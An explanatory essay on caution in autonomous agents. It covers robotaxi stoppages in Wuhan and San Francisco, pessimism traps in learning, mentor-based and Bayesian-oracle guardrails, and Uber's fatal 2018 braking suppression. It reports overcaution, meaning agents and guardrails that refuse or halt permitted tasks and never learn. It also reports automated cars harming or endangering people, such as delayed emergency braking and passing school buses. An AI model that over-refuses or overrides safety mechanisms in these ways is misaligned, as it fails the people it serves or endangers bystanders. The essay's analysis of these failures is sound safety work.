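On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so about a tenth of them may have stopped.

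The police blamed a "system failure" but didn't say what had failed. Their investigation was still open in late April, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. This is plausible, but the article gives no source for it.

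If that explanation is right, the cars stopped because they lost their connection, not because they were uncertain about the road. A car that halts whenever it loses its connection will do so however low its uncertainty score, so a looser caution threshold wouldn't have kept it moving. Baidu would have to change the fallback so that each car could reach the kerb without the cloud. A draft Chinese standard would in effect require this.

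In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars were working as designed, and better information about the outage could have reduced their requests. But the same event could easily have caused both problems. Smith points out that if the power cut had also brought down wireless communications, Waymo's cars couldn't have received any remote assistance.

### How many helpers there are, and how often they are wrong

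According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The agents advise the cars but don't steer them. Only a team in the United States that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

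The length of a queue depends on how many agents there are, how long each request takes and how often cars ask for help. If each request takes one minute, 70 agents can clear 70 a minute, which is enough for 829 cars if each asks no more than about once every 12 minutes. If each request takes five minutes, the agents can clear only 14 a minute, and each car can ask only about once an hour. Even these estimates assume that no other city needs help at the same time. The SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of agents to cars in operation or to say when it would have more capacity.

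The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their helpers intervene, and none would answer. Waymo did disclose average network delays of 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. Such delays could matter if the scene is changing fast, but they are tiny compared with a wait of several minutes in a queue.

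A remote agent's prompt answer can still be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote agent about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

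The car was right to stop, but it then asked for help and followed dangerous advice. One case can't give us the error rate that Chow's rule needs, but it does undermine the assurance all seven companies gave Markey's office that their cars would ignore such advice. In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection played a part, or whether the agent lacked a US driving licence. His complaints on both points mainly concern Waymo's overseas staff, but this agent was in Michigan.

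Helpers probably make more mistakes when hundreds of cars are waiting, because they have less time to look at each scene.

### Preparing for a burst of requests

The least disruptive precaution is to limit how many cars can be waiting for an answer at once. In the example, the helpers clear 20 requests a minute whether 200 cars are on the road or 800. The company could therefore park 600 of the 800 cars at the kerb, instead of leaving them stopped in junctions, and lose almost no crossings.

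To keep every wait below two minutes, the company could allow 40 open requests and hold all other cars back until a place became free. This works only if a car asks before it reaches the junction, while it can still pull over or take another route. Some cars need to go first, such as one blocking an ambulance or carrying a sick passenger. The helpers should then turn to the cars whose movement would free the most others. According to the SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system, but the published account doesn't describe its rules.

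Many of the requests in a blackout are about the same thing, so one answer can serve the whole fleet. If 200 junctions are dark and a helper confirms each of them once every ten minutes, the fleet generates 20 requests a minute, however many cars it has. An answer can be shared only if it is the same for every car, such as whether the signal is working. Each car must judge for itself whether there is a safe gap in the traffic, because that changes from second to second.

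Sharing answers also spreads mistakes. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus misled one car, but a wrong entry on a shared map could mislead hundreds. For example, a police officer might start directing traffic at a junction that the map still lists as a four-way stop. Shared answers should expire after a few minutes, and a car should ignore any that conflict with its own sensor readings.

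Extra staff can help, but they need to start within minutes. In the example, more than half of the eventual queue forms in the first ten minutes, and removing the queue with staff alone would take four times as many helpers. Agents who normally serve other cities could fill some of the gap in a local emergency. The hotline for first responders needs its own staff. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to emergency services.

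A drill can show whether these arrangements work together. The company could replay the requests of 20 December with a fleet twice as large, then cut the mobile connection to some test cars while somebody phones the hotline, ideally without warning the staff who answer. San Francisco had an early sign of trouble on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. SFMTA wants companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies and to update them as their fleets grow. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for plans that also cover overwhelmed retrieval crews and people who depend on driverless cars to get around.

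The cars also need a default for when help is late. The company knows how long its queue is, so it can send each car the expected wait as soon as the car requests help. If the wait is long, the car should usually move to the kerb without help, like the robot on the cycle path. Markey's office reports that several companies design their cars to stop safely, typically at the roadside, if they can't reach a helper in time. It points out that this assumes a car can get to the roadside without help. A jammed street may have no free kerb, so it is safer to hold cars back before they enter the street.

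Similar planning applies to software agents. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the next morning 500 agents ask a company's accountants whether the new invoices are genuine. The agents can wait, but an accountant who faces 500 nearly identical questions may approve them all unread, including one about a forged invoice. It would be better to group the questions so the accountant can confirm the new layout once, and to show any invoice with a changed bank account separately.

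### Waymo's changes and the later stoppages

Waymo says it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. The alert could save time, since 55 minutes passed between the start of the burst and the end of the ride service. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training. It says it has improved its arrangements for bringing in extra staff, but Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company gave no numbers.

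The later stoppages in 2026 had other causes, so they don't show whether these changes would work in another blackout. In March, residents of Culver City, California, filmed Waymo cars getting stuck at the same right turn over several days. FOX 11 could not establish why (*Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*). A company that grouped its stops by location would quickly notice such a pattern and could send cars another way until it found the fault.

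On 4 July, traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge trapped Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery and had to be towed. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens stalled, but SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. Crowds and unexpected road closures had blocked the cars, so caution may have played little part. An emergency plan still has to cover this case, because a car with a flat battery can't use any fallback that requires it to move.

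On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymo cars again blocked junctions. One stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city at about 11 a.m. Stopping before deep water is often right. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It is unclear whether the software update that followed made the cars more hesitant in November. Either way, pausing the service when the forecast turned bad would have kept most of the cars out of the flooded junctions.

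Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued another recall two days later, this time over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Police had directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout. Waymo's update after the blackout was meant to let its cars cross dark junctions more decisively, so the company needs to test it at junctions where an officer signals the cars to wait.

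## Letting a cautious agent learn from what it avoids

When a robotaxi company pauses its service before a storm, its cars avoid flooded streets but gain no experience of them. An agent can get stuck this way permanently in a pessimism trap, where it avoids an option it is uncertain about and so never gets the experience that would reduce its uncertainty. A caution threshold can create this trap whenever the uncertainty score falls only with experience. For example, a delivery robot that turns back at every red-brick pavement never records the images its world model needs to predict red brick.

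### A better route that the robot never takes

Suppose the robot can reach a street by a familiar road or a new footpath, and a trip scores 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't (the figures here are invented). The robot has used the road so often that its average score there, 0.5, is reliable. The footpath's true average is 0.8, but the robot has tried it only twice and succeeded once, so its observed average there is also 0.5.

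The robot ranks the routes by a 95% lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of each route's true average. For payoffs between 0 and 1, one standard formula is

lower bound = average − √(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of tries. After two tries, the footpath's bound is 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, so the robot takes the road. It learns nothing about the footpath by doing so, and it makes the same choice on every later trip.

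| Tries of the footpath | Average payoff | Amount subtracted | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 17 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

If the footpath averaged 0.8, it would overtake the road at 17 tries, when its bound reaches 0.503. The two early tries averaged only 0.5, so the robot would need about 21 tries in total, or 19 more.

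Choosing a lower confidence level wouldn't help, because subtracting any amount from 0.5 still leaves the footpath with a lower score than the road. Even if both early tries had succeeded, the bound would be 0.13 and the robot would still reject the footpath, so bad luck isn't the cause.

Over 1,000 trips, the trap makes about 300 parcels late. If the footpath had turned out to get only 20% of parcels there on time, the 19 extra tries would have made about 6 parcels late. If those are the only two possibilities, the tries are worthwhile when the footpath has more than about a 2% chance of being the better route. For a robot with only 20 trips left, the chance would have to be about 49%. A company therefore has a good reason to share data between its robots, since all of them can then benefit from one robot's tries. But a late parcel is a mild failure. If a failed try could injure someone,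 the company would first have to find a way to limit the harm.

### The same trap in economics and philosophy

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, modeled a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price as a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where each pull earns money and gives information. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand, because at some point another experiment costs more than it is expected to bring in. So an agent can fall into a pessimism trap even when it reasons correctly. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that learning can be even more limited when buyers respond strategically to the experiment, because the seller often does best with prices that reveal nothing.

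The trap doesn't require a confidence bound either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March argue that people and organisations can look averse to risk simply because they repeat what has worked.

Suppose 100 robots each try a new route with an average reward of 0.5, the same as the old one. About 25 of them fail twice and never go back, so their estimate stays at 0. If the other 75 keep using the route and learn its true value, the average estimate across the fleet is 0.375. The average is too low, even though no robot prefers caution, because the robots correct overestimates by trying the route again but never correct the underestimates that made them avoid it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased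 Beliefs* extends this to learners who merely choose a disappointing option less often. Visiting avoided places now and then may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

The philosopher Jennifer Morton describes a "pessimism trap" in which people who face poverty or discrimination see others like them fail at ambitious goals, and may reasonably choose more modest ones. The next person has even fewer examples of success. Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions*, model this as an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and disregard what they know themselves.

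In their model, people choose one after another between an ambitious option and a modest one. Each person has a private hint about which is better, and can see what earlier people chose but not how it turned out. Suppose the ambitious option is better and each hint is right 70% of the time. If the first two people choose the modest option, a third whose hint favours the ambitious one counts two hints against one and chooses the modest option too. Everyone after that is in the same position and does the same. With these figures, about 16% of communities settle on the worse option.

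When a single agent is in a trap, nobody has collected the evidence it needs. In the social version, the community has the evidence, because most people's hints favour the better option, but their choices no longer reveal it. A fleet of robots could have both problems. If a shared map records only where robots turned back, 200 robots may avoid a street because of two early decisions. The company should also record each robot's uncertainty score and what happened when a robot went ahead.

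Blum and colleagues show that a subsidy can break a cascade only if it is the right size. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. After two modest choices, a person whose hint favours the ambitious option thinks that option has a 30% chance of being right, so a subsidy above 0.4 changes that person's choice. Someone with the opposite hint thinks the chance is 7% and needs about 0.85. A subsidy of 0.6 therefore persuades only the people whose hints favour the ambitious option, and their choices become informative again. A subsidy of 1 persuades everyone, so later people learn nothing from those choices and return to the modest option when the subsidy ends. Learning is easier for a robot company because it can order robots onto the footpath and record the results.

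Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the risk and long investment that ambitious choices often involve. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, Ravichandran (2026) returns to the model and questions its assumption that people are perfectly rational. The assumption helps show that even perfectly rational people can get trapped, but makes it harder to judge whether the subsidies would work on real people.

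### Why pessimism suits a fixed dataset

Pessimism is a good rule for an agent that must learn from existing records and can't try anything new. A hospital, for example, may want to learn a treatment policy from old patient files without experimenting on patients. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the danger of choosing whatever looks best in such data. An option that appears only once or twice can look excellent by luck, and the agent can't try it again to check.

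Suppose the records contain ten worthless options, each tried once, and each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The luckiest of them will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. An eleventh option is really worth 0.5 and was tried 100 times, so its estimate is usually within 0.2 of the truth. An agent that picks the highest average will usually choose a worthless option. If it first subtracts 1.645 standard errors from each average, the luckiest option typically drops to about −0.1 and the well-tested one to about 0.34. The agent will then usually choose the well-tested option.

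Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, a pessimistic agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 × the expected total of the penalties along the best policy's path

Gaps in the data about bad options therefore do little damage. The paper also shows that, for one widely studied class of problems, no method can do much better in the worst case. But the guarantee is weak when the data cover the best option poorly. In the two-route example, the penalty for the footpath is 0.87, so the theorem allows a loss of up to about 1.7, although the reward for a trip is never more than 1.

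The same penalty becomes an obstacle once the agent can collect new data. Agents that learn by trial and error often add an exploration bonus to uncertain options to encourage themselves to try those options. Jin and colleagues point out that the penalty is this bonus with its sign reversed. A robot that added 0.87 to the footpath's average, instead of subtracting it, would take the footpath on its next trip.

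If a company trains its robots on old records with a penalty for unfamiliar actions and leaves the penalty in place, the robots will probably stay overcautious. They will mostly repeat familiar actions, so the new records will have the same gaps as the old ones, and retraining on them won't help. The company needs a separate rule for when and how the robots may try unfamiliar actions to fill those gaps.

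### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that stays pessimistic but learns by sometimes handing control to a mentor. The mentor can be a person or an existing program that is known to be safe. The agent has a collection of world models, each with a probability that it updates as it gains experience. At every step, it does the following:

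1. It selects the most probable models until together they hold more than a set share of the probability, β, such as 95%.
2. It looks for the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world.
4. It hands over to the mentor if this reward exceeds the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero.

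The random draw gets the agent out of the trap. If it is still plausible that the mentor could do much better, the agent will sometimes hand control to the mentor and observe the result. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

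The safety result covers events that have never happened before, including ones the agent's designers didn't think of or can't define. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The proof uses a world model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No past experience can contradict this model. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering it, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

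The chance that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model, and c is the initial probability of the imagined model divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 10%, keeping this chance below 5% requires β to be at least 99.995%. A long period of watching the mentor beforehand could raise w and so reduce the β required.

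These results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers, that rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The performance guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't specify how many steps that takes. Cohen and Hutter have a practical algorithm only when the collection of world models is very simple, and they present the agent as an ideal for engineers to approximate.

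The safety result also applies to harmless events that have no precedent, such as crossing red brick for the first time. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would wait for its mentor to do it first. This would be manageable if one demonstration covered all red brick, but tiresome if every street counted as new. If the mentor never takes the footpath, the robot can match the mentor's performance without ever taking it.

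### A guardrail based on the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that can reject an agent's proposed actions. The guardrail uses the data so far to estimate how probable each of its theories about the world is. It rejects an action if the chance of harm is above a limit, C, under any sufficiently plausible theory.

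The guardrail uses a parameter, α, to decide which theories are plausible enough to include. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and includes a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α includes more theories and so makes the guardrail stricter. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the included theories is at least as high as the true risk at every step.

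They tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, each described by ten features. A hidden list determined which features added to an action's average reward, and the agent had to infer this list from noisy rewards. The game ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a certain level, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

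With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Rejecting fewer actions raised the reward up to a point, but at the loosest limit the games began to end too early for the agent to collect much. With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the harm estimates of all the theories. The experiment shows that α controls how cautious the guardrail is, but gives little evidence that using the most cautious theory gives a better trade-off between safety and reward than averaging.

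The formal guarantee applies only when α is very small. The hidden list had 1,024 possible versions, all equally probable at the start, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α to be below about 0.00005. The limit on each action also has to be much lower than the acceptable total risk, because risk accumulates over steps. A limit of 10% per action allows a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 steps, and keeping the total below 5% requires a limit of about 0.2%.

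This guardrail can also create a pessimism trap. When it rejected every action, the game ended and the agent stopped learning. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit even a very large dataset and still wrongly predict harm. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. A demonstration helps if it gives the guardrail evidence against those theories.

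### When an avoided action has no recorded outcome

A robot that defers to an operator can learn by recording what the operator did and how it turned out. But if the operator turns back too, nobody finds out whether going ahead would have been safe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

In an invented example, robots refer 1,000 situations to operators, who go ahead in 600 and turn back in 400. Six of the 600 runs, or 1%, end in a mishap. The operators probably turned back in the more dangerous situations, perhaps after noticing something the robots' sensors missed, so the risk of going ahead in all 1,000 is likely higher than 1%. The records don't include what would have happened in the other 400, so from the records alone, the total number of mishaps could be anywhere from 6 to 406.

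The company can narrow this range by choosing 50 of the 400 avoided situations at random and sending the robot through them slowly, with someone beside it. If 2 of the 50 runs end in a mishap, the estimated risk in the avoided situations is 4%, so going ahead everywhere would cause about 22 mishaps, a rate of 2.2%. With only 50 runs, the true rate among the 400 could be anywhere from about 0.5% to about 14%. Going slowly may also prevent mishaps that would happen at normal speed, which would make the estimate too low.

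Random choice matters because each case tried then represents a known number of avoided cases, in this example 8. If the staff chose the 50 that looked easiest, the company would learn little about the rest from the results. Some of the 400 may be too dangerous to try, such as those with an open trench. The company should exclude these from the draw and apply the estimate only to the situations that could have been chosen.

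A person who demonstrates is also more useful than one who only approves. Cohen and Hutter note that someone supervising an agent may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. An operator who drives the robot across red brick gives it images and an outcome, while one who presses "continue" mainly shows that they are willing to let it try.

### Ways to try what the agent avoids

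A silent trial is the safest way to collect real data. A person does the job while the system runs in the background and records what it would have done. Suppose an employee drives the robot through a new district 300 times without trouble, and the robot would have stopped in 240 of those runs. The company learns that the threshold is far too strict for the district, and the world model gets 300 runs of new images. The trial mainly takes the employee's time. But it can't show what would have happened if the robot had turned left where the employee turned right, and a careful driver may rarely get into the kinds of trouble that the robot would.

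Simulation costs less and can include dangerous situations. Its main weakness is that it can lower the uncertainty score without supplying evidence about the real world. If a company trains its world model on simulated ice that is less slippery than real ice, the model may have low uncertainty scores on icy pavements even though its predictions are still wrong. A simulator is therefore useful for finding failures and choosing which real trials to run, but the company should set the final threshold using real cases.

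SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with a setting known to be safe and tries new ones in the real world. It assumes that nearby settings give similar results, and uses what it has measured so far to limit which settings it tries next. Suppose a robot on red brick must be able to stop within 1 metre. At 2 km/h, it stops within 0.5 metres, and its engineers are confident that each extra km/h adds at most 0.25 metres, so the robot may try 4 km/h. If it stops within 0.7 metres at that speed, it may go up to 5.2 km/h.

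This approach can be slow, and it is safe only if the assumption about nearby settings holds. A patch of ice, for example, could break that assumption by making the stopping distance jump. The algorithm also can't cross a range of unsafe settings, so it may never find a good setting on the other side.

A fixed exploration budget is simpler. The company allows a set number of real tries, or a set amount of expected harm, and stops when the budget runs out. Suppose 19 tries at walking pace each have a 5% chance of a mishap that counts as 10 units of harm. Their expected harm is 9.5 units, about the same as five stops at 2 units each. If the robot would otherwise stop at the same place 1,000 times a year, the tries are clearly worthwhile. They would not be acceptable if a single failure could kill someone, even if the average looked favourable. The company would then have to rely on silent trials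 and simulation, or keep avoiding the situation.

The budget should go to uncertainty that experience can reduce, not to noise such as moving leaves. The company should also check how often the robot would use what it learns, because a better route to a street with one delivery a year isn't worth 19 tries.

Some options also give better results with practice, so a few early tries can make them look worse than they are. Ravichandran studies this case as the "improving" bandit problem and shows that experience with similar problems can help an agent choose a strategy. A delivery company, for example, could use records from earlier districts to estimate how many runs a robot usually needs on a new surface before its performance levels off, then set the budget high enough to allow that many runs.

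Even with a well-chosen budget, some options will look bad by chance, and others will change after the robot has rejected them. A footpath that was icy in January may be the best route in April, so the company should schedule new trials of the places its robots avoid.

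## Telling justified loosening from erosion under commercial pressure

If a delivery robot has used a footpath many times without trouble, its company has a good reason to loosen the caution threshold there. More often, the request will come from customers and sales staff who are tired of late parcels. Their complaints are evidence of how much the stops disrupt deliveries, but not of how many hazards the robot would fail to stop for with a looser threshold.

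Erosion is the repeated loosening of a threshold until passing it no longer changes behaviour in the cases that matter. The people responsible may not notice it, because each change can look reasonable and any harm comes long after the benefit.

### Three requests to halve the false stops

False stops annoy someone every day, and a manager who halves them can show the result within a week. Missed stops are rare, and nobody complains about the many that do no harm, such as when a robot drives past an open trench and happens not to fall in.

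In an invented example, uncertainty scores average 0 in harmless situations and 2 in hazardous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Each quarter the robots carry out 10,000 harmless tasks and meet an average of one hazard. The company starts with a false-stop rate of 10%, then halves it three times.

| False-stop rate | False stops per quarter | Hazards caught | False stops avoided for each extra hazard missed |
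|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 76% | – |
| 5% | 500 | 64% | 4,000 |
| 2.5% | 250 | 52% | 2,000 |
| 1.25% | 125 | 40% | 1,100 |

Each halving lowers the catch rate by 11 or 12 percentage points but avoids only half as many false stops as the previous one. Suppose a missed hazard is as bad as 2,500 false stops. The first halving is worthwhile because it avoids 500 false stops and adds harm equivalent to about 310. The second avoids 250 and adds about the same harm, so the company should refuse it. If managers approve each request because the last one went well, they will approve all three and leave the company slightly worse off than before the first.

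Counting missed hazards won't reveal the problem in time. The expected number rises from 0.24 to 0.6 per quarter, but even at the loosest setting, 55% of quarters pass without one. The company would need about five years of records to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase, even if its staff noticed every missed hazard.

### The braking delay in Uber's test cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software handled emergencies.

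Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held off braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take control. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

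If the hazard was still there after one second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. If even that much braking wouldn't prevent it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
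| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched between "vehicle" and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software saw an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software put a bicycle fully in the car's path and began to suppress braking |
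| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The braking limits probably mattered more than the delay. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. If the car had started to brake at once within those limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph. (These are rough calculations from the logged speeds, and they assume that the brakes respond instantly.)

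Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Fortune (2018) quotes an earlier reason that the NTSB attributed to Uber, which was to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior".

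### What the NTSB concluded and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. She had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. But it concluded that Uber had increased the risk by preventing emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

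Uber was relying on human operators as a fallback, but it had recently weakened that fallback. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. A company that delays braking to give a person time to act needs to know how often that person is watching.

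Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Some of these may have followed unnecessary stops. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* suggests a narrower rule that raises the certainty required for hard braking only when another vehicle is close behind. This would avoid the most dangerous false stops and keep full braking available when the road behind is clear.

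Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it had made several changes:

- It had shortened the suppression in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it.
- The car now braked hard in an emergency even if this would only soften the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere.
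- Each car had two employees again.

Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But its cars were limited to 25 mph in Pittsburgh, down from 45 mph in Tempe, so the result doesn't show whether false alarms would increase at higher speeds. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Better recognition removed the need to choose at the last second between a false stop and a missed stop.

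The press has linked the braking decision to commercial pressure. Business Insider's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* cites employees and internal documents indicating that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for around April. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees. Uber's leaders later downplayed the story and implied it wasn't factual. Fortune also cites a New York Times report that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

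These claims are plausible, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither a demonstration ride nor a launch date. Its criticism of Uber's risk assessment doesn't depend on them. Engineers who honestly wanted to prevent rear-end crashes would also have needed to test what the delay did when the hazard was real.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

A company can also have good reasons to loosen its early precautions. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo said it had adopted its confirmation checks at junctions with dead traffic lights "out of an abundance of caution" and was now refining them to suit its larger fleet.

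The blackout supports this change, because the checks had become more burdensome. But we would also need to know how often a helper's answer changed what a car was about to do. If helpers had disagreed with the car once in 10,000 times, removing most of the checks would lose very little, but if they had disagreed once in 20, the company would need a replacement for their judgement. Waymo's post doesn't give this figure, and the number of dark signals its cars crossed can't replace it, because helpers had confirmed some of those crossings.

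Waymo has also made its cars more assertive in ordinary traffic. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, who said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars become disruptive. Expansion is a commercial reason, but disruption also affects other road users, so we can't judge from his stated reasons whether the change was justified.

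The Wall Street Journal also describes a Waymo that began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front. This saves a second or two at each crosswalk but leaves less margin if someone turns back. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. These anecdotes show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, or whether the cars have become more dangerous overall.

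Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people on average. But it compares Waymo with people, not with Waymo's earlier software, so it is weak evidence about the more assertive driving. The overall crash rate could also stay low while the cars got worse in a rare situation.

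A stopped school bus is one such situation. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over a fault that could make its cars drive past buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms after slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing.

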